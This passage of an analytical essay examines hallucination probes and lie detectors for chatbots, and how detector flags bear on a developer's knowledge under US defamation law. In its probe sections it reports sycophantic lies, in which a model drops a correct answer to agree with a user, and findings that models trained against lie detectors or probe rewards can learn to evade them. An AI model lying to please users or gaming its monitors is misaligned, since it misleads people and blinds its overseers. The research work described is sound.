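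Part of this success has little to do with the model's knowledge. In a smaller trial, Wang trained the same kind of probe on a copy of Qwen3-8B with random weights, which has no knowledge of finance. It still reached about 0.63, so the wording of the questions and answers evidently contains some clues. A probe on the real model also kept most of its advantage when it used only activations from before the answer began. There is no statement to judge at that point, so the probe must be detecting questions that the model tends to get wrong. That is useful, but it is more like an error rate for a narrow category of questions than evidence about one answer.

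Probes also transfer badly between tasks. Wang's probes lost between 0.07 and 0.16 of AUROC when moved from one set of financial questions to another. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (Mrykhin and Malykh, 2026) tested linear probes on trivia, school mathematics and medical exam questions. Probes on the two larger Qwen3 models scored 0.70 to 0.78 when the training and test questions came from the same set. Probes on another model, Gemma 3 12B, scored only 0.51 to 0.57 when trained on two of the sets and tested on the third. A developer that wants to detect false criminal accusations should therefore train and test its probe on criminal accusations.

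### Errors that resemble knowledge

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for some of these failures. They argue that activations mainly show whether a model is recalling something about its subject, regardless of whether what it recalls is true. A model that knows nothing about Brenda Johnston isn't drawing on any association with her name when it completes "was born in the city of" with "Portland". But if it writes that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, it is drawing on a strong association that would also help it answer correctly that he studied there.

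To separate the two kinds of error, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the sentence and measured how much the model's prediction changed. A large change meant that the error depended on what the model associated with the name. For LLaMA-3-8B, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.93 when distinguishing correct answers from errors that didn't depend on such an association, but 0.69 for errors that did. After being trained to decline, the model likewise refused 82% of questions that led to errors without an association but only 33% of those that led to errors based on one.

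This is partly good news for little-known people. In the least popular third of the subjects, 94% of all answers were errors not based on associations, the kind that probes detect well. But token probability detected them nearly as well, with an AUROC of 0.86. The errors based on associations were mostly about well-known subjects, such as public figures. The errors about Keene and Battle may also be based on associations, since Keene really did go to prison and Battle's name is almost the same as a convicted terrorist's, but nobody has tested this. The experiment covered only short sentence completions by two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, so larger models may differ.

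The activations can come from a model other than the one that wrote the answer. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, gave a second model the source documents, the question and the finished answer, and trained a probe on the second model's activations. The probe detected answers that the documents didn't support with AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.89, while asking the second model whether the answer was supported gave only 0.42 to 0.73. A successful probe therefore doesn't show that the model that wrote the answer "knew" it was false, because a probe on a different model's activations can also detect the problem. The method could suit AI Overviews, since it compares an answer with its sources, but it would miss a falsehood that the sources contain.

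### What lie detectors detect

Many other experiments train probes to detect lies, often using a model instructed to deceive. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested how far such probes generalise. They argue that some directions in a model's activations separate truth from falsehood for almost every kind of statement, some do so for only one kind, and others fall in between.

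In one study, probes were trained on Llama 3.3 70B with statements about definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four. But these probes did little better than chance on sycophantic lies, in which the model dropped its original answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. They also failed when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement went against what the user expected. A probe trained on all the data did well in every case, so the model does have a general direction for truthfulness, which the probes trained on narrower data had not isolated.

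Many of the statements were as simple as "A triangle has three sides". The model surely represents most of those correctly, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well a probe would work on a businessman's criminal record that was absent from the model's training data or that the model learned incorrectly. The sycophancy result is more relevant to defamation. A user convinced that a neighbour is a thief may get a chatbot to agree, and a probe trained on plain facts could miss it.

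von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, had three models play 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. Most of the eight earlier probes they tested seemed to work, but they could have succeeded just by recognising the instruction to play a character. The researchers therefore put truthful answers after the same instruction. On Llama 3.3 70B, one probe's AUROC then fell from 0.90 to 0.33, which means that it usually rated the false answers as more truthful than the true ones. Another stayed at 0.90.

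In another test, the true answer broke the instructions. The prompt asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe had to compare "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong brackets, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows the format. All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.4, and the exception failed a different test completely. Most of them had apparently been detecting whether the model was following instructions. Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new probe on data that included examples where the instructions demanded a false answer. It scored 0.98 on the characters and perfectly on the other tests.

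However, they had excluded every question that a model got wrong when answering normally, which also ruled out ordinary hallucinations. They did this because they were testing whether a probe could recover information the model demonstrably had. The new probe's success is good evidence that it detects some lies, but doesn't show whether it would detect an honest mistake.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how such a mix-up arises. In a simple game, the prompt contains a secret value, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true value and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be tracking either. On a version of Gemma-2-9B that always deceived rivals, such a probe had an AUROC of 0.006 in conversations with rivals, which means it was almost perfectly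 backwards. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000, so the activations did contain the true value. But the prompt contained it too, so this experiment doesn't test factual errors either.

The same ambiguity could affect a probe for hallucinations. If most of the true statements in its training set were about famous people and most of the false ones were about unknown people, the developer couldn't tell from the labels whether the probe had learned to detect falsehood or obscurity. If it had learned obscurity, it might flag true statements about a local businessman and pass false ones about a senator. To prevent this, the developer would need plenty of true and false statements about both groups.

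### Probe scores as training rewards

Developers can also use probes to change what a model writes. In *Features as Rewards*, a paper from the interpretability company Goodfire, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) did this with Gemma 3 12B. One pair of probes found claims in the model's long answers that were probably hallucinated. The model then had to maintain, retract or correct each claim. Other probes scored its retractions and corrections, and the researchers trained the model to earn higher scores. Scoring with probes cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for having a large model search the web for every reward.

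The complete system hallucinated 58% less than the original model. Of those 58 percentage points, 10 came from the trained model making fewer errors by itself, 13 came from resolving errors the probes flagged, and 35 came from putting those corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. The trained model made about as many claims as before, so it hadn't improved simply by saying less. The same system, Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search, supplied both the training labels and the final grades, which could make the results look better than they are, although the researchers also checked samples by hand.

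A model trained against a probe may learn to produce activations that score well without becoming more accurate. The developer would then lose its means of finding the falsehoods that remain. Prasad and colleagues reduced this risk by computing the rewards from a frozen copy of the original model, whose activations the training couldn't alter. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, found that training with a lie detector can make a model honest or teach it to evade the detector. A developer that trains this way should keep a separate test, such as a sample of outputs that staff check by hand.

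### How often a flag is right

Even a good probe can produce mostly false alarms when falsehoods are rare. Take the service that makes 1,000,000 statements a day, 20,000 of them false, and suppose a probe catches 80% of the false statements and wrongly flags 10% of the true ones. It flags 16,000 falsehoods and 98,000 true statements, so its precision is

16,000 / (16,000 + 98,000) ≈ 14%.

Six out of seven flagged statements are true. If the probe wrongly flags only 1% of the true statements, the false alarms fall to 9,800 and precision rises to

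16,000 / (16,000 + 9,800) ≈ 62%.

Only in this second case is a flagged statement probably false. In general, if a share r of all statements are false, and the probe flags a share t of the false ones and a share f of the true ones,

precision = rt / (rt + (1 − r)f).

With r = 2% and t = 80%, precision passes one half only when f is below about 1.6%.

Published probes mostly fall short of this. In Obeso and colleagues' tests on long answers, the best probe caught 72% of invented details on Llama 3.3 70B but wrongly flagged 10% of genuine ones, which would give a precision of about 13% in this service. Al Zami and colleagues compared six lie detectors on four models using stricter cut-offs, which flagged 1% of honest answers. The best result was 47% of lies caught. A probe that did equally well on this service's falsehoods would have a precision of about 49%. Stricter cut-offs raise precision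 but miss more falsehoods. Cundy and Gleave's detector caught 99.8% of lies when they let it wrongly flag a quarter of honest answers, but only 35% when they allowed no false alarms.

A precision figure from one setting can also be badly wrong in another. Prasad and colleagues report that their monitoring probes caught 56% of hallucinations with a precision of 85%. Their prompts invited long, detailed answers, which tend to contain many errors. If 30% of the claims in those answers were false, the probes would have wrongly flagged about 4% of the true claims. In a service where only 2% of statements are false, probes that caught errors and flagged true claims at the same rates would have a precision of about 21%. Rathmayr and colleagues saw a similar effect. Their probes scored about 0.75 on F1, a measure that combines precision with the share of errors caught, across a test where 35% of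 answers contained unsupported content. On two models with error rates near 10%, the score fell to about 0.40.

The score itself can mislead in the same way. Researchers often train probes on equal numbers of true and false statements, or weight the two groups equally. Suppose a probe is well calibrated on such a balanced set and gives a new statement a score of 0.9. The odds that it is false would be 9 to 1 if half of all statements were false. In the service, where the odds before seeing the score are only 2 to 98, they become

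9 × (2 / 98) ≈ 0.18,

which is a probability of about 16%. The score would have to exceed 0.98 before the statement was more likely false than true. A developer can make this correction easily if it knows its error rate, but someone who reads "0.9" in an internal log might not realise that it's needed.

A probe with a precision of 14% can still be useful for deciding what to check. The 114,000 statements it flags contain 80% of the day's falsehoods, and each is about seven times as likely to be false as an average statement. Reading them all at five minutes each would take about 9,500 hours a day, so the developer would probably need a second automatic check, such as a web search. This check might catch 90% of the falsehoods it received and wrongly flag 5% of the true statements. If its mistakes were unrelated to the probe's, both checks would flag 14,400 falsehoods and 4,900 true statements,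 a precision of about 75%.

The original probe would also be much more precise on the service's 500 daily fraud accusations, of which 300 are false. At the same rates, it would flag 240 false accusations and 20 true ones, so 92% of the accusations it flagged would be false. It would miss the other 60 false accusations, which would make up a quarter of those it didn't flag. These figures assume that the probe works as well on accusations as on everything else, which the evidence on transfer gives good reason to doubt. To find out, the developer would have to check a sample of flagged and unflagged accusations by hand.

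## Whether a score on one output is knowledge, and whose

Suppose the developer's staff do check a sample by hand, and find that 92% of the fraud accusations their probe flags are false. The chatbot then writes that John Smith, who sits on a small American town's council, defrauded his former employer. The probe flags the sentence, but the user sees it anyway. As an elected official, Smith would have to prove actual malice. He could argue as follows:

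1. The flag shows that this particular accusation is probably false.
2. The developer's software raised the flag before the user saw the accusation.
3. Whatever the software registers, the developer knows.
4. The developer released the accusation anyway.

If this argument works, a detector gives its owner knowledge about particular outputs hundreds of times a day. A good detector would also provide the way of knowing that was missing in Mark Walters's case against OpenAI. The Georgia judge said, in a passage quoted in the Delaware Superior Court's *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), that Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI had "any way of knowing" that the output would probably be false.

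Whether a score arrives in time depends partly on engineering. A probe can score each token as the model produces it, but methods that need a finished answer work in time only if the software holds the answer back. Many chatbots display text while the model is still writing, so a user may read an accusation before any check on it has finished. Some developers may score stored conversations overnight. The flag in Smith's case would then come after the user had seen the accusation, and would matter only if the chatbot repeated it.

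The claim that the developer "released" the accusation also needs qualifying, because a chatbot shows its answers by default. Staff decided, at most, what the software should do with flagged accusations in general, and nobody at the company decided to show this one.

### Lottery tickets and buses

Philosophers have long argued about whether a statistic can establish anything about a single case. Suppose you hold a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning, and the draw has taken place but you haven't seen the result. Most people would say you don't know you have lost. Now suppose your ticket is for a smaller lottery, and a newspaper prints someone else's numbers as the winning ones. Newspapers make mistakes, so there is still, say, a one-in-a-million chance that you won. Most people would say you know you lost, although the probability is the same as in the first case.

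Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, use a property called sensitivity to explain how learning from a newspaper that your lottery ticket lost differs from inferring it from the odds. A belief is sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it had it been false. The belief based on the newspaper is sensitive because, if your ticket had won, the newspaper would probably have printed your numbers and you would have believed that you won. The belief based on the odds is not, because the odds would have been the same either way.

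They apply this to a standard puzzle about evidence. A bus injures someone, and a witness who is right 70% of the time says that it belonged to the Blue Bus Company. Courts will accept that evidence. If the only evidence is that the company runs 70% of the buses in the area, courts usually won't hold it liable. If the bus had been red, the witness would probably have said so, but Blue Bus would still have run 70% of the buses. The puzzle derives from *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), in which a Massachusetts court rejected a driver's claim because she had shown little more than that the defendant ran the only regular bus route on the street.

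Enoch and colleagues, like the other philosophers in this debate, write about what evidence a court should accept, not what a defendant knew, so applying their arguments to a developer's state of mind is an inference. But the cases are similar. An error rate is like a market share. If 60% of fraud accusations are false, that figure would be the same whether or not Smith had committed fraud. A program that searches court records for Smith's name is more like the witness. If he had been convicted, the program would probably have found the case and raised no flag.

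### Tracking a statement or its category

Two detectors can be right equally often even if only one of them checks evidence about the particular accusation. Detector A flags every fraud accusation against someone who appears in fewer than ten documents. Detector B searches court records. Suppose 80% of the accusations each one flags are false. If Smith appears in only five documents, Detector A will flag a fraud accusation against him whether or not he is guilty.

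A developer can test for this by comparing true and false statements of the same kind. Suppose staff collect 100 true and 100 false fraud accusations against little-known people. Detector A flags all 200. Detector B flags 80 of the false ones and 30 of the true ones. The useful figure is

Pr(flag | false) / Pr(flag | true),

which is 1 for Detector A and about 2.7 for Detector B. A ratio of 1 means that the flag reveals only which category the statement belongs to.

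Some real detectors look a lot like Detector A. Wang's probes on financial questions kept most of their advantage even when run before there was an answer to judge. Checks that compare an answer with its sources are closer to Detector B, although they track only whether the source supports the statement.

Confidence scores fall in between, because they can depend on the facts about Smith, but only through what people have written about him. If Smith had defrauded his employer, a local newspaper might have reported it, the model might have trained on the report, and its answers about him might have been more consistent. If nobody published anything about his case, the score would probably be the same whether or not he committed the fraud.

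Sensitivity can't be the whole test of knowledge. In *Sensitivity, Safety, and the Law*, Enoch and Spectre discuss an example from the philosopher Ernest Sosa, in which someone drops a rubbish bag down a chute and believes it has reached the basement. They would believe this even if the bag had caught on something. Yet most people would say that the person knows where the bag is, because bags so rarely get stuck. A very accurate category might give knowledge in the same way. But a detector whose flags are wrong one time in five, or even one in twelve, is much less reliable than the chute.

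### Knowing that a statement is false and doubting it

A flag from Detector A probably doesn't give anyone knowledge that Smith is innocent. But Smith doesn't need to prove that the developer knew he was innocent, because actual malice also includes reckless disregard, which requires only serious doubt. The holder of the one-in-a-million ticket may not know that it lost, but if he announced that he had won, we would say he seriously doubted it. The philosophical objection to statistics therefore weakens the claim that the developer knew the accusation was false much more than the claim that it had reason to doubt it.

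Sarah Moss, an American philosopher, offers a way to express this. Her *Knowledge and Legal Proof* (2022), which Jotwell reviewed, tries to explain why courts often reject purely statistical evidence even when it makes guilt extremely probable. Moss argues that legal proof requires knowledge, but she also thinks that people can know probabilities. A civil court might not know that a bus was blue, but might know that it was more likely blue than not. In the notation for outputs, a developer could satisfy

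K(Pr(F(x)) > ½)

without satisfying K(F(x)). The first formula says that the developer knows output x is probably false. That is close to the "high degree of awareness of probable falsity" that the US Supreme Court described in *Garrison*.

Moss doesn't think a bare statistic is enough even for this kind of knowledge. She argues that when we judge a person, we should often keep in mind that they may be an exception to the statistics, and market shares can't rule that out. *Reconsidering the rule of consideration* (Smartt 2020) argues that Moss's account should be rejected, and shows that it depends crucially on this moral norm. The norm would matter less in Smith's case anyway, because it protects people from others who assume the worst of them on the basis of statistics, whereas the flag counts in Smith's favour. A developer that withheld the accusation because most such accusations are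 false would not wrong him. So even someone who accepts Moss's norm has little reason to deny that the developer could know the accusation was probably false.

Enoch and colleagues don't think courts should value knowledge for its own sake. They ask readers to choose, for their children, between a criminal justice system that convicts only on evidence philosophers would admire and one that convicts fewer innocent people. They think preferring the first would be a kind of fetishism. They distrust market-share evidence because of its effect on incentives. Suppose only ten of the thousand people at a stadium bought tickets. If a court would hold any spectator liable on that figure alone, buying a ticket would give no protection, so the law would give people less reason to buy one. This objection doesn't help the developer, because the developer can avoid liability for flagged accusations by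 withholding them.

Lewis Ross, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, goes further and argues that statistics alone can sometimes justify civil liability. In *Justice in Epistemic Gaps*, he points out that a rule against such evidence also harms people, because it guarantees some victims will lose. One of his examples is British workers who developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, after several employers negligently exposed them to it. On a medical theory popular at the time, a single fibre could cause the disease, so a worker could not show whose asbestos was responsible. In a series of cases beginning with *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), British courts relaxed the usual rules of proof for these workers.

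People defamed by chatbots face a similar gap, because no reporter wrote the accusation and there may be little evidence of what anyone thought besides scores and audit results. But the asbestos employers had been careless, and the only thing the workers couldn't prove was which employer had caused the disease. Ross's argument is therefore most useful to someone who can show that a developer carelessly omitted a precaution that would have stopped 40% of its false accusations, but can't show that the precaution would have stopped the one about them. It helps Smith less, who is trying to use statistics to prove that the developer was at fault.

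### Employees, log files and collective knowledge

Smith also assumes that the developer knows whatever its software registers. A company has no mind of its own, so courts use rules of attribution to decide whose knowledge counts as the company's. In the United States, the basic rule goes back to *New York Central* (1909). *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*, a University of Chicago Law Review article, explains that the Supreme Court held in that case that corporations may be "charged with the knowledge and purposes of their agents". If an engineer reads Smith's flag at work, the developer will usually count as knowing about it.

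A detector isn't an agent in this sense, because the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them. So if a score is in a log file that nobody has read, the company has the information, and may be careless not to look at it, but nobody there has doubted anything because of it.

A plaintiff faces the same problem when hiring an expert to probe the model and testify that it "knew" the accusation was false. Even perfect evidence that the model represented the statement as false would concern only the model, while courts such as Delaware's require plaintiffs to prove actual malice by the people responsible. The testimony would be more useful for proving negligence, because it could show that the developer had a practical way to catch the error.

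Smith might instead rely on the doctrine of collective knowledge, which attributes to a company the combined knowledge of its employees. The best-known example is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), in which a bank was prosecuted for failing to report cash withdrawals by a customer, McDonough, who used several cheques to take out more than $10,000 at a time. The trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting rule, a second knew another part and a third knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. The bank objected that this would let a jury convict it for poor internal communication. A federal appeals court approved the instruction, reasoning that large companies divide up knowledge and shouldn't escape responsibility by doing so.

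But there was evidence that one head teller knew the withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to file a report because McDonough was "a good customer". Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael (2026), in *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics*, argue that the court seems to have relied on her in finding that the bank broke the law wilfully. They are lawyers at a firm that defends companies, but their reading fits the opinion. They also report that the Justice Department doesn't want to prosecute companies over knowledge scattered among employees, though it has left room for exceptions.

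Civil courts have often been sceptical too. In a 2010 case about false claims for government money, a federal appeals court refused to let a plaintiff combine "scraps of 'innocent' knowledge" held by officials who may never have spoken to each other. Diamantis's related criticism, in *Functional Corporate Knowledge*, is that the doctrine can expose companies to charges that require knowledge when they were merely negligent in handling information.

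The closest precedent for Smith is *First Equity Corp. v. Standard & Poor's Corp.* (1988), because it applied the actual malice test to a publisher, although the claim was for fraud. Investors said Standard & Poor's had misdescribed what holders of certain Pan American Airways bonds would receive if they converted them into shares. Standard & Poor's employees disagreed about what the description meant, and the investors argued that the employees' combined knowledge showed recklessness. Judge Michael Mukasey rejected this argument. He accepted that a company may be charged with its employees' collective knowledge, but held that it can't be reckless unless at least one person there is.

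Suppose an engineer at the developer knows that 92% of flagged accusations are false, a product manager knows that the chatbot releases flagged accusations, and only the log contains Smith's name. Under *First Equity*, neither employee's state of mind amounts to serious doubt about what the company is publishing, and a court can't combine the two states of mind to create it. Even the instruction in *Bank of New England* would not quite be enough, because it added up what employees knew, and no employee knew about Smith's flag.

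If the engineer also knows that the chatbot releases flagged accusations, then a single person knows that the company is publishing statements, most of which are false. The remaining difficulty is that the engineer has never heard of Smith.

### *Quoine v. B2C2*

Singapore's highest court faced a similar difficulty in a dispute over cryptocurrency trades. B2C2, a trading firm, traded on Quoine's exchange using software written by Maxime Boonen. Boonen had programmed it to offer ether at 10 bitcoins per ether if the exchange had too few other orders to set a normal price. On 19 April 2017 a fault at Quoine caused its system to buy ether automatically for some customers at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued, among other things, that the contracts were invalid because B2C2 had known that the buyers were mistaken about the price.

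No human at B2C2 knew about the trades when its software made them. The legal scholars Low and Mik had warned that a trader using such software could therefore never know of the other side's mistake, however obvious it was. They thought this couldn't be right, but they also found it unrealistic to say that a programmer knew of a future mistake. Walters later raised much the same worry about OpenAI's defence.

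The Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) answered by looking at Boonen's state of mind when he wrote the program. It asked whether he knew, or ought to have known, that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept the offer, and whether he was trying to exploit such a mistake. He didn't have to foresee the exact mistake, because the legal test concerns "a type or class of mistake". The court also said that the relevant period continues until the software makes the contract. If the programmer or whoever runs the program learns of the mistake before then and lets the program continue in order to profit from it, that knowledge counts too.

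B2C2 won on this point because the majority found that Boonen had not known of the buyers' mistake. According to Asia Law Network, a legal information site, one judge dissented and would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have understood about the trades. That test would make it easier to hold a company responsible for its software, but it is closer to negligence than to actual malice.

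The majority's reasoning supports Smith on an important point, because an engineer who sets the rules for flagged accusations can know what class of statement the system will publish without knowing whom it will accuse. If that engineer later learns from an audit that most of the flagged accusations are false and leaves the rules alone, the court's point about later knowledge also applies.

There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on *Quoine*. It is a Singapore contract case and doesn't bind American courts, which require proof of actual malice for each defamatory statement. It also concerned a deterministic program, which Clifford Chance's *Singapore Court of Appeal Allows Claims Against Cryptocurrency Exchange* (2020) defines as one that always produces the same output from the same input. Boonen chose the price of 10 bitcoins himself, but nobody at the developer chose to accuse Smith.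 Kingsley Napley (2019), a British law firm, noted after the trial that the case might have been much harder if the computer had set its own price limits.

But this difference matters less once there is a detector. The model may choose its words partly at random, but the rule for releasing them is usually simple and fixed, such as "show every answer, whatever its score" or "block accusations scored above 0.98", and a person chose it. A court following *Quoine* could examine what that person knew about the statements the rule would let through, without having to find a state of mind in the model.

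### Four cases

The table applies American defamation law to four versions of Smith's case, assuming that 92% of flagged fraud accusations are false. The answers are inferences from the rulings above.

| What happened | Knowledge of falsity | Reckless disregard | Negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software logged the score and nobody read it | No | Probably not | Probably |
| The score triggered a warning to the user | No | Possible, but unsettled | Probably, if blocking was easy |
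| Staff set a threshold, but crossing it triggered nothing | Probably not | Probably, if they knew what a flag meant | Yes |
| The detector existed but was switched off | No | Only with other evidence of doubt | Depends on why |

If nobody read the log or knew how reliable the flags were, it's hard to find anyone who doubted the accusation. Smith would have to persuade a court that a log file can have a state of mind, and neither *First Equity* nor *Bank of New England* went that far. The result would be different if the person in charge of releases had read in a monthly report that 92% of flagged accusations were false. They would not need to have seen Smith's name, at least on the reasoning in *Quoine*.

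Negligence is a better claim for a private person, who usually doesn't have to prove actual malice. On an average day the probe flags 240 false fraud accusations and 20 true ones. If each false accusation costs its victim $100 and withholding a true one costs users $100, blocking all 260 would prevent $24,000 of harm at a cost of $2,000. A reasonable company that had already paid for the scores would use them. Ignoring the same probe's flags on statements in general would be easier to excuse, because blocking all of those would remove 98,000 true statements to stop 16,000 false ones.

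A jury can also misread logs. The meaning of a 0.99 score beside Smith's name depends on the error rate for that kind of statement, but the score looks like proof that someone knew, especially after everyone has learned that he is innocent.

A warning attached to one accusation is much more informative than a general warning under every answer. Suppose the chatbot displays the claim about Smith with a note that it "may be inaccurate". The note helps the developer argue that a reasonable reader wouldn't have taken the accusation as fact. But it also helps Smith, because somebody designed the software to recognise doubtful accusations and publish them with a note. Google argues in *Starbuck* that even general warnings negate an inference of malice, and Judge Adams left that question open.

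The wording of the note should matter. "May be inaccurate" understates a 92% chance that an accusation is false, and a developer that adds it could still be liable, like someone who repeats a rumour. The wording "our checks suggest this is false" would be more honest, but users would wonder why the chatbot had shown them the accusation. Blocking is the better response to a fraud accusation this unreliable. A warning makes more sense when most flagged statements are true, since blocking them would remove a lot of accurate information.

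Smith's case for actual malice is strongest if staff set a threshold, knew that most accusations above it were false, and let the chatbot publish them unchanged, perhaps because they wanted the flags only for a chart of error rates. At least one person would then have known both what the flags meant and what the system did with flagged accusations. If that person was responsible for publication, a court could reasonably find reckless disregard. The court would find it harder to conclude that the person knew the accusation against Smith was false, because one in twelve flagged accusations is true and nobody had looked at his.

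The developer would answer that *Sullivan* and *St. Amant* require doubt about the statement in question, and that its staff had only a statistic about a group. That answer is fairly weak, since the group consists of accusations the software had individually flagged, and the staff had no reason to think Smith's was one of the exceptions. But the law is unsettled on whether someone at the developer must have thought about Smith, and American courts could still require it.

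The result also depends on what staff believed. Suppose they confused the error rate for flagged accusations with the rate for all statements, and so honestly believed that only 14% of flagged accusations were false. They would then have thought the accusation against Smith was probably true, so they might have been negligent but would not have had serious doubts. Smith would need clear and convincing evidence that they knew the real figure, such as an audit report they had discussed. The 92% doesn't have to meet that standard of proof, because it measures the chance that the accusation was false, not the chance that somebody doubted it.

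A blocking threshold can create a similar problem. If staff block only accusations with at least a 90% chance of being false, they knowingly release accusations with an 85% chance of being false. If they block everything above 30%, each accusation they release is at least 70% likely to be true. Courts haven't said whether a 30% chance of falsehood amounts to serious doubt, but an 85% chance surely does. A developer's choice of threshold is therefore good evidence of how much doubt it was willing to accept, if its scores are calibrated for that kind of accusation.

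If the detector was switched off, the accusation against Smith had no score, so there was no flag to ignore. He could still show reckless disregard with other evidence, for example that the person responsible for releases knew 60% of the chatbot's fraud accusations were false. In *Bank of New England*, the jury could also convict if the bank's failure to report came from "flagrant organizational indifference". But banks had a legal duty to file those reports, and Nyquist and colleagues stress that regulations also imposed a specific duty in other cases that used similar reasoning. Smith would have to identify a comparable duty to run a detector.

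A private plaintiff could use the unused detector to prove negligence. Developers often argue that a proposed safeguard is impractical, but a developer that had already built the detector would have trouble making that argument. If the developer kept the original answer and either kept the activations or can recompute them, an expert could run the detector on the accusation and see whether it would have been flagged. That test could prove that the precaution would have helped this victim.

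The reason for switching it off would then matter a lot. A company may have acted reasonably if it switched off its detector because the detector delayed every answer by ten seconds or blocked mostly true statements, but probably not if it did so to save a trivial amount of money. If an email shows that staff switched it off to avoid having a record of which accusations were false, Smith could also argue that they were wilfully blind.

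## What each rule gives developers reason to do

A developer that wants no record of its system's false accusations can choose never to build a detector for them. If it is liable only for falsehoods it knows about individually, this choice can save it money even when the detector would prevent far more harm than it would cause.

### The cost of finding out

System B, the better of the two calibrated scoring systems, gives only 24.5% confidence to 20,000 of the service's million daily statements, and 15,100 of those are false. For simplicity, suppose that every falsehood costs its victim $1, whatever it is about, and that withholding a true answer costs $0.10. Suppose also that the detector costs $2,000 a day to run. Withholding all 20,000 statements would prevent $15,100 of harm and cost

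$2,000 + 4,900 × $0.10 = $2,490.

The benefit exceeds the cost by $12,610 a day, or about $4.6 million a year.

The table shows what the developer would pay each day under three rules. It assumes that everyone with a valid claim recovers the full $1, that the developer bears the $0.10 itself because disappointed users go elsewhere, and that courts treat a score of 24.5% as enough to show fault.

| The developer is liable for | No detector | Detector, doubtful statements withheld | Detector, scores ignored |
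|---|---|---|---|
| Only falsehoods it knows about individually | $0 | $2,490 | $17,100 |
| Falsehoods it carelessly failed to prevent | $15,100 | $2,490 | $17,100 |
| Every falsehood | $20,000 | $7,390 | $22,000 |

In American defamation law, the top row roughly describes claims by public figures and the middle row claims by private people. Under the top row, a developer's cheapest choice is to have no detector. Henderson and colleagues warn that where liability requires recklessness or worse, developers may protect themselves "by not inquiring into what their model says or why". They add that repeatedly correcting a model may increase a company's legal exposure, because the corrections suggest that the company knew what kinds of harm the model could cause.

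In the top row, a developer that builds a detector and withholds the doubtful statements pays for the detector but owes no damages. Only a developer that ignores the scores owes the large damages. However, real scores don't fall into two clearly separate groups. Wherever a developer sets its cut-off, it will release some statements that only just passed, and its logs will show that it had some doubt about them, so a cautious lawyer might reasonably advise against creating those logs.

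### When a developer would build the detector anyway

Customers may pay for accuracy. Even without legal pressure, the detector would pay for itself if each falsehood it removed brought in more than about 16.5 cents of extra revenue ($2,490 / 15,100). Developers compete on accuracy, which is partly why they publish their error rates.

But customers mostly pay to avoid errors that hurt them. In *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, the economist Kip Viscusi (2012) points out that people will pay less for a product that may injure them, but they consider injuries to others, such as pedestrians, to the extent that tort liability makes them pay. Someone defamed by a chatbot is usually, like the pedestrian, not the customer. An employer who rejects an honest applicant because of a chatbot's mistake also loses something, but will probably never find out.

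If the detector has a fixed cost of $2,000 a day, it is worth running only for a service that makes more than about 137,000 statements a day. For a service that makes 10,000, the detector would prevent $151 of harm a day at a cost of about $2,005.

The lower two rows depend on victims recovering their losses. If only a share s of them do, the detector saves the developer s × $15,100 in damages, which exceeds $2,490 only when s is above about 16.5%. Below that share, none of the three rules gives the developer a financial reason to build the detector. Recovery could realistically be that rare, because most victims never learn what a chatbot told somebody else. Courts could offset this by awarding more than the actual loss in the cases that reach them. Economists often justify punitive damages this way, but Viscusi finds that actual awards have little connection to any such principle.

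### Purposeful avoidance and wilful blindness

Courts have some ways to deal with people who avoid learning the truth. The best-known example in defamation law is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Harte-Hanks Communications, Inc. v. Connaughton* (1989), about the Ohio newspaper that ignored a judicial candidate's tapes. A week before the election, the paper had reported that a grand jury witness accused the candidate of "dirty tricks" and said he had promised work and a Florida trip to both her and her sister. Its staff never contacted the sister, the most important witness to the bribery charges behind the story. The editorial director testified that he had expected to learn nothing new from the tapes, but the jury evidently didn't believe him. It awarded the candidate $200,000, nearly all of it punitive damages, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict.

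The Court also held that even an extreme departure from the standards of responsible publishers cannot prove actual malice by itself. So a public figure couldn't win just by showing that every other developer ran a detector and this one didn't. The unheard tapes also differ from a detector that nobody has built, because they already existed, listening to them would have taken almost no effort, and they concerned the accusation the newspaper was about to print. A developer without a detector has no comparable evidence about John Smith available to check.

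Wilful blindness is a related doctrine, mostly from criminal law. The U.S. Supreme Court applied it to a patent dispute over deep fryers in *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S. A.* (2011). Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, copied nearly everything except the appearance of a fryer made by its competitor SEB, using a model sold outside the United States that carried no American patent markings. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check for patents but didn't tell him that its fryer was a copy. The Court could see no reason for hiding this except to deny knowledge later.

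Under the Court's test, the defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. The Court rejected a lower court's test of "deliberate indifference to a known risk" because that test required neither a high probability nor active avoidance.

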